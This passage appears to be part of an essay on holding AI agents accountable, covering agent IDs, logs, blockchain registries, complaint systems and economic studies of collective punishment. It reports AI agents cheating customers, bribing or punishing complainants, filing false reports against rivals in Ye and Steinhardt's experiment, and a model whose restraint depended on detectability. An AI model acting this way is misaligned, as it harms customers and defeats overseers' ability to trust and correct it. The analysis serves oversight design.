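To judge an agent by its record, people need to know which agent they are dealing with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as every Boeing 747 has its own registration. Anyone about to deal with that instance could use the identifier to look up information about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that identifiers could connect harms done to several counterparties and link agents to the agent that created them. An identifier could also lead to a person or company that can answer for what the agent does.

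An identifier for one chat session can carry a reputation only if it is linked to things that outlast the session. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests linking an agent's identity to its operator, its model or software version, the payments and tasks it is allowed to carry out, and evidence of its past behavior. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends making the identity specific enough to distinguish otherwise identical agents. A customer could then tell whether a breach came from one copy, one shop's instructions or the model itself.

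*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Only seven published the stable technical details that a website needs to recognize them. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify where they came from.

Activity records could help with the other steps. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes logs of what an agent receives and does, which investigators could use to trace a harm to its source. Someone with a shop's logs could see whether its mistakes all went in the same direction. But the shop holds those logs, and it may be the party that broke the promise. Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies whose services an agent uses could keep logs too. A dishonest shop would find it harder to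 alter a payment company's record of refunds.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes independent records of what an agent did more important. Such records might also improve agents' conduct, if Andon Labs is right that Claude Fable 5's limits depended on how easily someone could detect an act.

An outside auditor's certificate could spare customers from reading logs, but only if the auditor carries out the audit. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

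### Public registries

A public blockchain can hold a record that no single company can delete. ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents launched in January 2026, uses blockchains to keep one registry of agents' identities and another of feedback about them. It also provides for a registry of independent checks on their work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on three blockchains up to May 13. It found about 173,000 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3, 4 and 15 percent of agents on the three blockchains had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The registry of independent checks wasn't yet running on any of the blockchains.

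Between 98.7 and 100 percent of the feedback, depending on the blockchain, came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. The rules stop an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another account. Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers' accounts got their first funds and flagged between 59 and 91 percent of the reviewers as probably coordinated. A shared source of funds doesn't prove coordination, but accounts in the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels. Without the flagged reviewers, 87 percent of the rated agents on the Base blockchain had no valid feedback left.

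Ratings are also very cheap to manipulate. Filing one typically cost between a quarter of a cent and about five cents. The registry's own summary is a plain average with almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one extreme rating could have brought the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even though it had 1,552 ratings. In the example with 1,000 counterparts, a false-report rate of one in a thousand per person was enough to make single complaints useless, and this registry lets anyone file as many reports as they like.

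Most of these faults have remedies. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a payment or a completed task with each rating, using a median instead of an average, and limiting the influence of accounts with the same source of funds. Proof of payment would help most, because it would show that the reviewer had at least been a customer. Free registration is harder to fix in a system meant to be open to all. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) points out that how much a registry entry means depends on how much it costs to create.

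*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a more careful record, which has not yet been tested. It would give more weight to work that an expert has reviewed than to work that has passed only an automatic check. It would also keep a separate history for each type of task, so that 500 successful debugging jobs wouldn't qualify an agent to audit a bank's security. Separate histories are sensible for judging skill, which may not carry over from one task to another, but they could make dishonesty harder to detect. If an agent's breach appeared only in its record for small refunds, clients who hired it for audits might never see it.

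### Complaints and incident reports

Victims could also report breaches to a shared database. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which people and other agents would report harmful incidents, with filters to remove spurious reports. This system would be especially useful for agents that run on their owners' computers, where no outside company keeps a log. In 2025, some civil society groups already collected reports of harm from AI, but governments and companies had not committed to responding.

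The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Both laws focus on severe harm, such as deaths. A shop that kept a million customers' refunds might not have to report it under either law, so its customers would depend on reviews and ordinary consumer protection.

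Reports to a regulator also may not reach other customers. Chan and colleagues note that companies may hesitate to report incidents that would damage their reputations, and that confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make them more willing. Confidential reports are a good way to learn how accidents happen, but they can't lower other customers' trust in the agent, so they may do little to deter deliberate breaches unless the regulator punishes those breaches.

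### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Records that reveal an agent's breaches can also reveal information about its customers. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents act for people in much of daily life, information about the agents is nearly the same as information about the people. Governments or companies could use it for surveillance, and criminals who obtained it could pick out valuable targets. Businesses also have reasons for secrecy, and Chishti and colleagues observe that outside reviewers may not be able to inspect an agent's work on a company's private code.

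Some AI companies already sell business customers confidentiality by keeping no logs or letting them delete the logs after a time. A client of an agent that ran on such a service would have only its own copy of what the agent promised. Real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's actions as they happen and stores nothing, avoids some of the privacy problem. It would catch an agent that revealed a password, but not one that promised a refund and failed to pay it two weeks later, because the promise looks proper when the agent makes it and the breach involves no action to check.

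Chan and colleagues would limit how detailed the records are and how many each party can see. An auditor could see a random sample of refunds with the names removed, and the public could see only the share of refunds that the shop paid on time. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's owner and reveal it only for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

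Signed receipts might expose many breaches with less intrusion. If the agent signed each promise with its identifier, the customer could keep the only copy and show it to others if her refund didn't arrive. Together with her bank statement, the receipt would show who promised the refund and that it hadn't arrived, without revealing anything about other customers. She would still have to notice that the refund was missing and decide that twenty dollars was worth pursuing.

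## Whether counterparts would respond together

When news of a breach reaches an agent's other counterparts, some may leave because they fear the agent will cheat them next. They don't need to coordinate, because each is better off leaving regardless of what the rest do. Others feel safe, perhaps because they are large clients or live where courts enforce small claims, so they would leave only for the victim's sake. An agent that has separated its counterparts well deals mostly with people who feel safe.

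### Why an unharmed customer may stay

Suppose a customer of the AI shop would lose 1 unit by moving to another shop and gain 10 if a protest made the agent treat everyone honestly. The protest succeeds if at least 100 of the 1,000 customers leave, so her departure changes the result only if exactly 99 others leave. This is most likely when each of the others has about a 10 percent chance of leaving, and even then its probability is only 4 percent. By leaving, she would gain 0.4 on average from the protest but lose 1 from moving, so she stays.

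Her chance of being decisive is even smaller in a larger crowd. With a million customers, of whom a tenth must leave, it is at most about 0.13 percent. Small protests are easier to start. If ten departures were enough and she expected about ten other people to leave, she would have a one in eight chance of being decisive. That chance is worth 1.25 to her, so she would leave.

Much therefore depends on how many people have to leave. In the earlier examples, one bystander leaving was enough to protect a single victim, but when the agent cheated 500 of its 1,000 counterparts, 334 of the other 500 had to leave to make the breach unprofitable.

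The agent can also pay them to stay. Cheating the 500 left it 3,000 ahead, so it could share that gain with the other 500 by giving each a discount worth almost 6, and still profit from the breach.

### Paying one person to accept another's loss

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) studied this tactic in the laboratory. Each group had a leader and two other players. The leader could leave both alone, take from both, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. A player lost 6 when the leader took from her, but the leader gained only 3. A leader who shared gave 1 of those 3 to the other player. The attempt failed only if both players challenged it, and a challenge cost the challenger something whether or not it worked.

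A favored player who cares only about money never challenges, since she would have to pay to do so and would lose her gift. The victim knows this, so he doesn't challenge either. Some people dislike the leader's conduct enough to resist anyway, but each has to guess whether the other player would resist too.

Cason and Mui compared the experiment's 378 participants with 144 from an earlier study. In some sessions, players met a new group every round. In others, they stayed together for eight rounds, for 50 rounds, or until a die roll separated them. In half of the conditions, the two players could privately tell each other their intentions before deciding whether to challenge. The leader knew about these messages but couldn't see them.

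Among strangers who couldn't communicate, leaders took from somebody in 92.5 percent of the later rounds. Keeping the same group together for 50 rounds lowered this rate to 67.4 percent. The rate was 79.8 percent in groups that lasted eight rounds and 87.9 percent in groups that the die could end at any time, which was too close to the strangers' rate to count as an improvement. Allowing strangers to send messages lowered the rate to 75.3 percent, and allowing messages in groups that stayed together for 50 rounds lowered it to below 45 percent.

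Repetition did so little because leaders also used later rounds to punish resistance. Cason and Mui examined eight-round games in which the leader took from a victim in at least six rounds. In nine of these, only the favored player had challenged him in the first round, and in eight of the nine he made her his next victim. A favored player who stood up for the victim risked taking the victim's place, with no assurance that the other player would then stand up for her. Early resistance could still succeed. In 30 of the games that ended peacefully, the leader had tried to divide the players at least once, and in 26 of those 30 the favored player had resisted.

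In another version, the players' labels changed at random every round, so the leader couldn't tell who had challenged him. Favored players then resisted 30.2 percent of the time instead of 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

The favored player's message mattered most, because everyone could predict the victim's intentions, but the victim needed to know the favored player's. When the favored player didn't announce that she would challenge, the two players resisted together at most 4 percent of the time. When both announced that they would challenge, they resisted together in 48 to 70 percent of cases.

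For an AI agent's counterparts, this suggests that a victim's public complaint will have less effect than a large client's threat to leave unless the agent pays. The comparison has limits. Two players can coordinate more easily than a million customers, but when both must act, either can ruin the effort by doing nothing. The players were also mostly students, and the stakes were small. Still, the leaders tended to punish whoever helped the victim, which should worry people who deal with software that can record every complaint.

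### Reacting faster than people can organize

An agent may not need to punish many people to stop a protest. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025) models activists who get chances to speak out at random times, one after another. Speaking out is worthwhile only if enough others do it too. Their opponent, who stands for the agent here, also gets chances to act at random times, and can use each one to punish a random activist who has spoken out. The opponent may be able to punish only once.

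A fast opponent can keep everyone silent with a single punishment. If the opponent is slow, everyone speaks out, because by the time it acts there are so many offenders that each has little to fear. Suppose that joining a large protest is worth 1 to each person and that being punished means a loss of 2.5. Once two people have joined, a third faces a one in three chance of punishment, an expected loss of about 0.83. This is less than the 1 he gains by joining, so he joins, and so does everyone after him.

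Now suppose that only one person has joined. A second would face a one in two chance of punishment, an expected loss of 1.25, so he joins only if he thinks the opponent is bluffing. But the opponent would punish, because once two people have joined it can no longer stop the protest and gains nothing by saving its one punishment. The second person therefore stays out. The first can foresee this, so he won't start if protesting alone is useless.

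This changes if everyone acts at once. To be sure of preventing a protest, the opponent then has to be able to punish a large share of the crowd, which is 40 percent with these numbers, or 400,000 of a million customers. Fearless participants also help the protesters if the opponent can't tell them from the rest, because it uses up punishments on them. But an opponent that can identify individuals and commit to punishing whoever speaks first no longer needs to be faster than the activists.

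An AI agent can respond to a complaint within seconds, as quickly as Jehiel and Leduc's model requires, and it usually knows who complained. It may also have an advantage that the opponent in the model lacks, since software can close 400,000 accounts almost as easily as one. If so, acting simultaneously would protect customers less than it protects demonstrators from a police force.

The agent may have no effective way to punish customers who join a boycott. Closing the account of a customer who is already leaving doesn't harm her, and it ends her purchases just as the boycott would. To deter her, the agent needs something she can't take with her, such as a deposit, years of stored files or a rating that other shops consult. Customers can also stop buying without saying so publicly, which gives the agent no statement to react to. The result therefore applies best to agents that hold their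 counterparts' money or data and to complaints that people make under their own names, and it applies poorly to a shop whose customers pay on delivery.

People could use their own software to act together. For example, a customer's assistant could collect secret pledges to leave and reveal them only once there were enough for the protest to work. Each customer would learn that others were willing before she risked anything, much as the players in Cason and Mui's games did.

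### The lenders who held together against Philip II

A coalition of lenders held together against Philip II of Spain, whom no court could force to repay. He stopped paying his bankers four times during his reign (1556–1598). In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth examined 438 of his loan contracts to find out why anyone kept lending to him.

The hardest test came in 1575, when Philip suspended payment on 12.3 million ducats, nearly twice his annual revenue. Genoese bankers who held about 70 percent of the debt negotiated as a group. The king also approached bankers separately and discussed exempting them from the suspension in return for new loans, the same tactic Cason and Mui's leaders used, but none accepted. Lending stopped until a general settlement in 1577, in which the king agreed to repay an average of 62 percent of what he owed and the bankers lent him another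 4.2 million ducats.

Drelichman and Voth give two reasons why no banker lent to the king while the others refused. The Genoese lent in overlapping partnerships and held one another's collateral, so they could have seized the assets of any member who did so or withheld payments due to him. Outsiders stayed away because they expected the king to default on them as well. He would have had little reason to repay a newcomer once he could settle with the bankers who supplied most of his credit. Von der Fehr and Harbord's merchants avoid an embargoed city for the same reason.

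The king also had few alternatives. The Genoese nearly monopolized the sale of his long-term bonds. He couldn't rely on savings, as the government in Bulow and Rogoff's model does, because foreign bankers sometimes didn't return his deposits. One Genoese banker failed to return 300,000 ducats.

This is strong evidence that a coalition can survive an attempt to divide it, but weaker evidence about why. Nobody deserted, so the records can't show what would have happened to a deserter. Other historians think the king settled because the bankers also stopped transferring money abroad. His army in Flanders then mutinied, and James Conklin argued in 1998 that this setback forced him to settle. Drelichman and Voth reject that explanation. The coalition's success was also limited. Its members lost more than a third of what the king owed them, and he defaulted again in 1596, costing them about 20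 percent.

Unlike Philip's Genoese bankers, an AI shop's customers are numerous, don't know one another and hold no collateral. A few large suppliers of computing power, payment services or credit could behave like those bankers if they lent or sold to the agent jointly. Small counterparts would benefit only if the suppliers treated a broken commitment to customers as a broken commitment to themselves.

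### Secret deals

A boycott is also vulnerable to private offers. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) study when future rewards and punishments can stop a group from breaking an arrangement together. They find that a group whose members' interests differ even slightly is easy to split, because the others can reward one member and punish another. If members can secretly pay each other, the group is much harder to split, because they can share the gains so that they all want the same thing.

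A boycott can fail if the agent makes a deal with one deserter. The other counterparts can respond later, for example by refusing to stand up for the deserter, but only if they can see what he received. Ali and Liu apply their theory to a labor market and find that firms and workers can sustain a wide range of wages over time if everyone sees what everyone earns. When only the employer and the worker know the wage, the prospect of future rewards and punishments has no effect.

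An AI agent that talks to each customer privately can offer each one a different discount. Published prices and terms would make such offers harder to hide, but they wouldn't necessarily help the weaker side. In the labor market, open wages let workers hold out for more when workers are plentiful, but let firms hold wages down together when they are scarce. An agent that could see what every rival paid its suppliers might similarly join those rivals in holding supplier prices down.

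### Customers who threaten false reports

If one report can make every counterpart leave, anyone able to file one has power over the agent. A customer who received her parcel could still demand a refund and threaten to report the shop if it refused. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) shows that such threats can destroy the cooperation that reports are meant to protect.

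In the model, a long-lived agent (called the "principal" in the paper) deals with a series of counterparts, meeting each one once. The counterpart decides how hard to work for the agent, and the agent then decides what to pay. Nobody else sees either choice, but the counterpart can send a message to everyone who comes later.

Suppose a supplier spends 10 to deliver goods, and a bad report would lose the agent 12 in future business. The agent pays the supplier 10 because refusing would lose it 12. But a supplier who delivers nothing can demand 11 for his silence, and the agent is still better off paying. The supplier earns 11 by delivering nothing and at most 2 by delivering the goods, so he doesn't deliver. Every later supplier has the same incentive, so the agent's future business is worth nothing. A bad report can then no longer hurt the agent, so it stops paying, and there is no trade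 in any equilibrium of the model.

The threat works equally well for suppliers who did their part and those who didn't. This problem doesn't come from the honest mistakes and accidental false reports that make single complaints unreliable, since every supplier knows exactly what happened.

Similar schemes have appeared on real platforms. Barron and Guo describe a network of Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and deterred refund requests by writing scathing reviews of guests who complained. Sellers in eBay's early days threatened to give bad ratings to buyers who complained, and a study found that this lowered sellers' effort and buyers' satisfaction. In both cases the host or seller used the threat, so an AI shop that could rate its customers might silence them in the same way.

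Barron and Guo don't expect everyone to behave like this, since counterparts who strictly prefer to tell the truth wouldn't. When extortion is costly, so that only some people attempt it, trade continues, but the best response to a bad report is usually milder than it would be if nobody attempted extortion. So even a minority of extorters is a reason not to want everyone to leave at the first report.

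### What an investigator should check

Barron and Guo find that investigating whether the agent paid usually doesn't help, because it doesn't show whether the agent owed anything. Investigating what the counterpart did works better. A report should carry more weight when there is evidence that the person who filed it kept her side of the bargain.

Suppose others ignore a supplier's report against the agent unless an investigator concludes that the supplier delivered. The investigator reaches that conclusion in 90 percent of cases where the supplier did deliver and 20 percent of cases where he didn't. If a supported report costs the agent 15, the agent's expected loss from a report is 13.5 when the supplier delivered and 3 when he didn't. The supplier can demand about that much in each case, so he delivers, because that leaves him 3.5 after his costs of 10, while extortion gains him 3.

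The agent pays for this arrangement, because the supplier earns more than his costs. The agent also has a reason to fabricate evidence that the supplier failed. For refunds, a courier's record that the parcel never arrived, if the shop can't alter it, would be more useful than the shop's own record that it didn't pay the refund. A signed promise to refund a particular customer also helps, because it shows the agent accepted the claim.

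A close relationship also protects against extortion. If the agent and a supplier will work together again, the supplier risks something by extorting the agent, and the agent has something to gain by refusing. Barron and Guo find that, if the agent is patient enough, a relationship can support effort that costs up to three times the difference between what a good and a poor continuing relationship is worth to each party. That difference is close to zero when the agent can easily replace a customer and the customer can easily find another shop. These are also the customers who most need others to believe their reports.

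In Cason and Mui's games, hiding the players' identities made them braver. But hiding who complained also makes it harder to check whether the complaint was fair. An independent body could know the complainant's identity and withhold it from the agent, although in a small dispute the facts alone may reveal who complained.

### AI agents that report their competitors

The reporters may themselves be AI agents, and some of them lie. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put groups of language models in three simulated settings, where they marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. The agents could report one another for breaking the rules. Half of each group were good agents and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt told some of the bad agents to win at all costs, and instead trained others on bad advice and insecure code.

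At first, any report removed its target from the simulation. In the social media and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad advice and code filed many false reports against competitors, although their training did not involve reporting. Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same agents mostly told the truth, because removing someone who overfished left more fish for them. They apparently reported whoever they benefited from removing.

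Ye and Steinhardt then compared this rule with four others across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Their score measures how well a rule removes bad agents while sparing the others, and a score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

| What happened after a report | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| The target was removed at once | 0.74 | 3.14 |
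| A small model checked the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| As above, and a false report removed the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reports counted in proportion to the reporter's record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, which lied constantly. But it also removed good agents that had made a mistake, and in one case it did worse than chance. The rule with growing penalties never had the highest peak, but it came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. A designer who doesn't know what kind of liars to expect would probably choose it.

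Under the fourth rule, a reporter with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reliability of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*), so a newcomer starts at two thirds. After three valid and three false reports, reliability is still 0.56, so an agent can mix true and false reports and keep most of its influence. The last rule makes each false report count for more than the one before. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine, and the reliability of a reporter with the same record falls to 0.21. Four such reporters would then be needed to trigger a check that one newcomer can trigger alone.

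Like Barron and Guo's investigations, these rules reduce the power of people who misuse reports. But they depend on reporters who file often enough to build a record, which a rival's software would do and a customer who complains once in five years would not. The agents also competed directly with those they reported, which gave them a stronger motive to lie than most customers have. Ye and Steinhardt divided the agents into good and bad in advance, so the results don't show whether the threat of removal would have persuaded a calculating agent to behave.

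### Contracts that join separate promises

Contracts can make counterparts respond together without requiring them to make a sacrifice. A *cross-default clause* treats a breach of one contract as a breach of others. If a shop's customers could withdraw their deposits as soon as an auditor confirmed that it had cheated anyone, they would lose much less by leaving. They would also have a selfish reason to leave, since the last to withdraw might find no money left.

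That reason makes the threat believable, but it also makes the clause dangerous, because one confirmed breach by a careless employee could start a run on an honest shop. The clause would have to take effect only after breaches reached a certain size or number, and the agent could then cheat just below that limit. Large clients could also insist on such a clause and then waive their rights under it in return for a discount, as a favored player accepts a share of the leader's takings.

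Victims could instead sell their claims. The economists Broner, Martin and Ventura argued in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* (2010) that foreigners can lend to a government that has no wish to repay them, as long as they can sell its debt to citizens whom it does want to repay. Similarly, a customer of the shop could sell her $20 refund claim for $15 to a large client, which would then deduct $20 from its next payment. To refuse the refund, the agent would have to quarrel with a client it needs. But this fails if the agent's terms forbid the sale of claims, or if the large client would rather keep the agent's goodwill than earn $5. If the agent could buy back the claims itself for $5 each, it would even profit from having refused the refunds.

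Customers can combine their claims in one lawsuit without leaving. A million unpaid refunds of $20 come to $20 million, which would easily justify legal costs that a single refund could not. Each customer still has to be identifiable and willing to let someone sue for her. Terms of service that make every customer pursue her complaint alone would prevent such a suit, so a customer who wants this protection has to check the terms before she buys.

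### Platforms and other powerful intermediaries

A marketplace or payment company can remove a dishonest agent with a single decision, so the penalty doesn't depend on customers who might each stay because leaving alone would change nothing. Removal works only if the agent has nowhere comparable to go. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, make this point about Bremen, which the Hansa expelled for refusing to join the embargo of Norway. Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the league for the next 74 years. Von der Fehr and Harbord also find that the German towns joined embargoes when it suited them, and that the league almost never used the threat of expulsion.

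A platform that takes a commission on an agent's sales loses money by removing a popular agent, but may lose little if a few customers are harmed. It may therefore act against small offenders and tolerate large ones. Some platforms try to police threats as well as breaches. Etsy, for example, forbids buyers to use a bad review to force a seller into a refund. But platforms with such policies acknowledge that they can do little about threats made outside their own messaging systems.

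Organized counterparts and intermediaries can also use their power to benefit themselves. Medieval guilds paid rulers for exclusive trading rights, as Dessí and Ogilvie stress, so the groups best able to resist a ruler often profited from the monopolies he granted. An association of an AI agent's largest clients might accept better terms for its members in exchange for staying silent about how the agent treats everyone else. Open membership and published settlements would make such a bargain harder, but would also make the association harder to manage.

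### Reputation with law behind it

Customers have the least need to coordinate when there is public enforcement. If a regulator has an even chance of discovering that the shop cheated 500 counterparts out of a total of 7,500 units, a fine of more than 15,000 makes the cheating unprofitable even if every other customer stays. This requires a regulator that can find the company, can make it pay, and cares about losses that are small for each victim.

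In his interview with Filan, Salib argued that reputation depends on law more than it appears to. Filan had suggested that AIs and people could trade on reputation alone, since he could warn others about a company that took his money without giving him a flight. Salib agreed that the economy would work much worse without reputation, but he asked Filan to imagine Apple with no legal rights. It couldn't enforce a large contract, recover money taken by someone who had the passwords to its accounts, or complain if a stranger demanded 10,000 iPhones and threatened to burn down its headquarters. Such a company would struggle to stay in business long enough to benefit from a good reputation.

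Salib accepted that some groups manage without courts, citing Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*. They tend to be small, close communities in which the same people trade repeatedly for modest sums. Someone who pays a stranger $6,000 for a home battery relies partly on the seller's ratings and partly on being able to sue if it never arrives. Filan added that his informal arrangements with friends work perhaps 80 percent of the time, which is tolerable for throwing a party but not for building a large company.

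Philip II's bankers are a partial exception, because they lent enormous sums to a king they couldn't sue. They otherwise fit Salib's description well, since they were few, dealt with one another constantly, and held one another's property. A million strangers who buy from an AI shop have none of these advantages, and would mostly need a platform, a regulator or a court to act for them.
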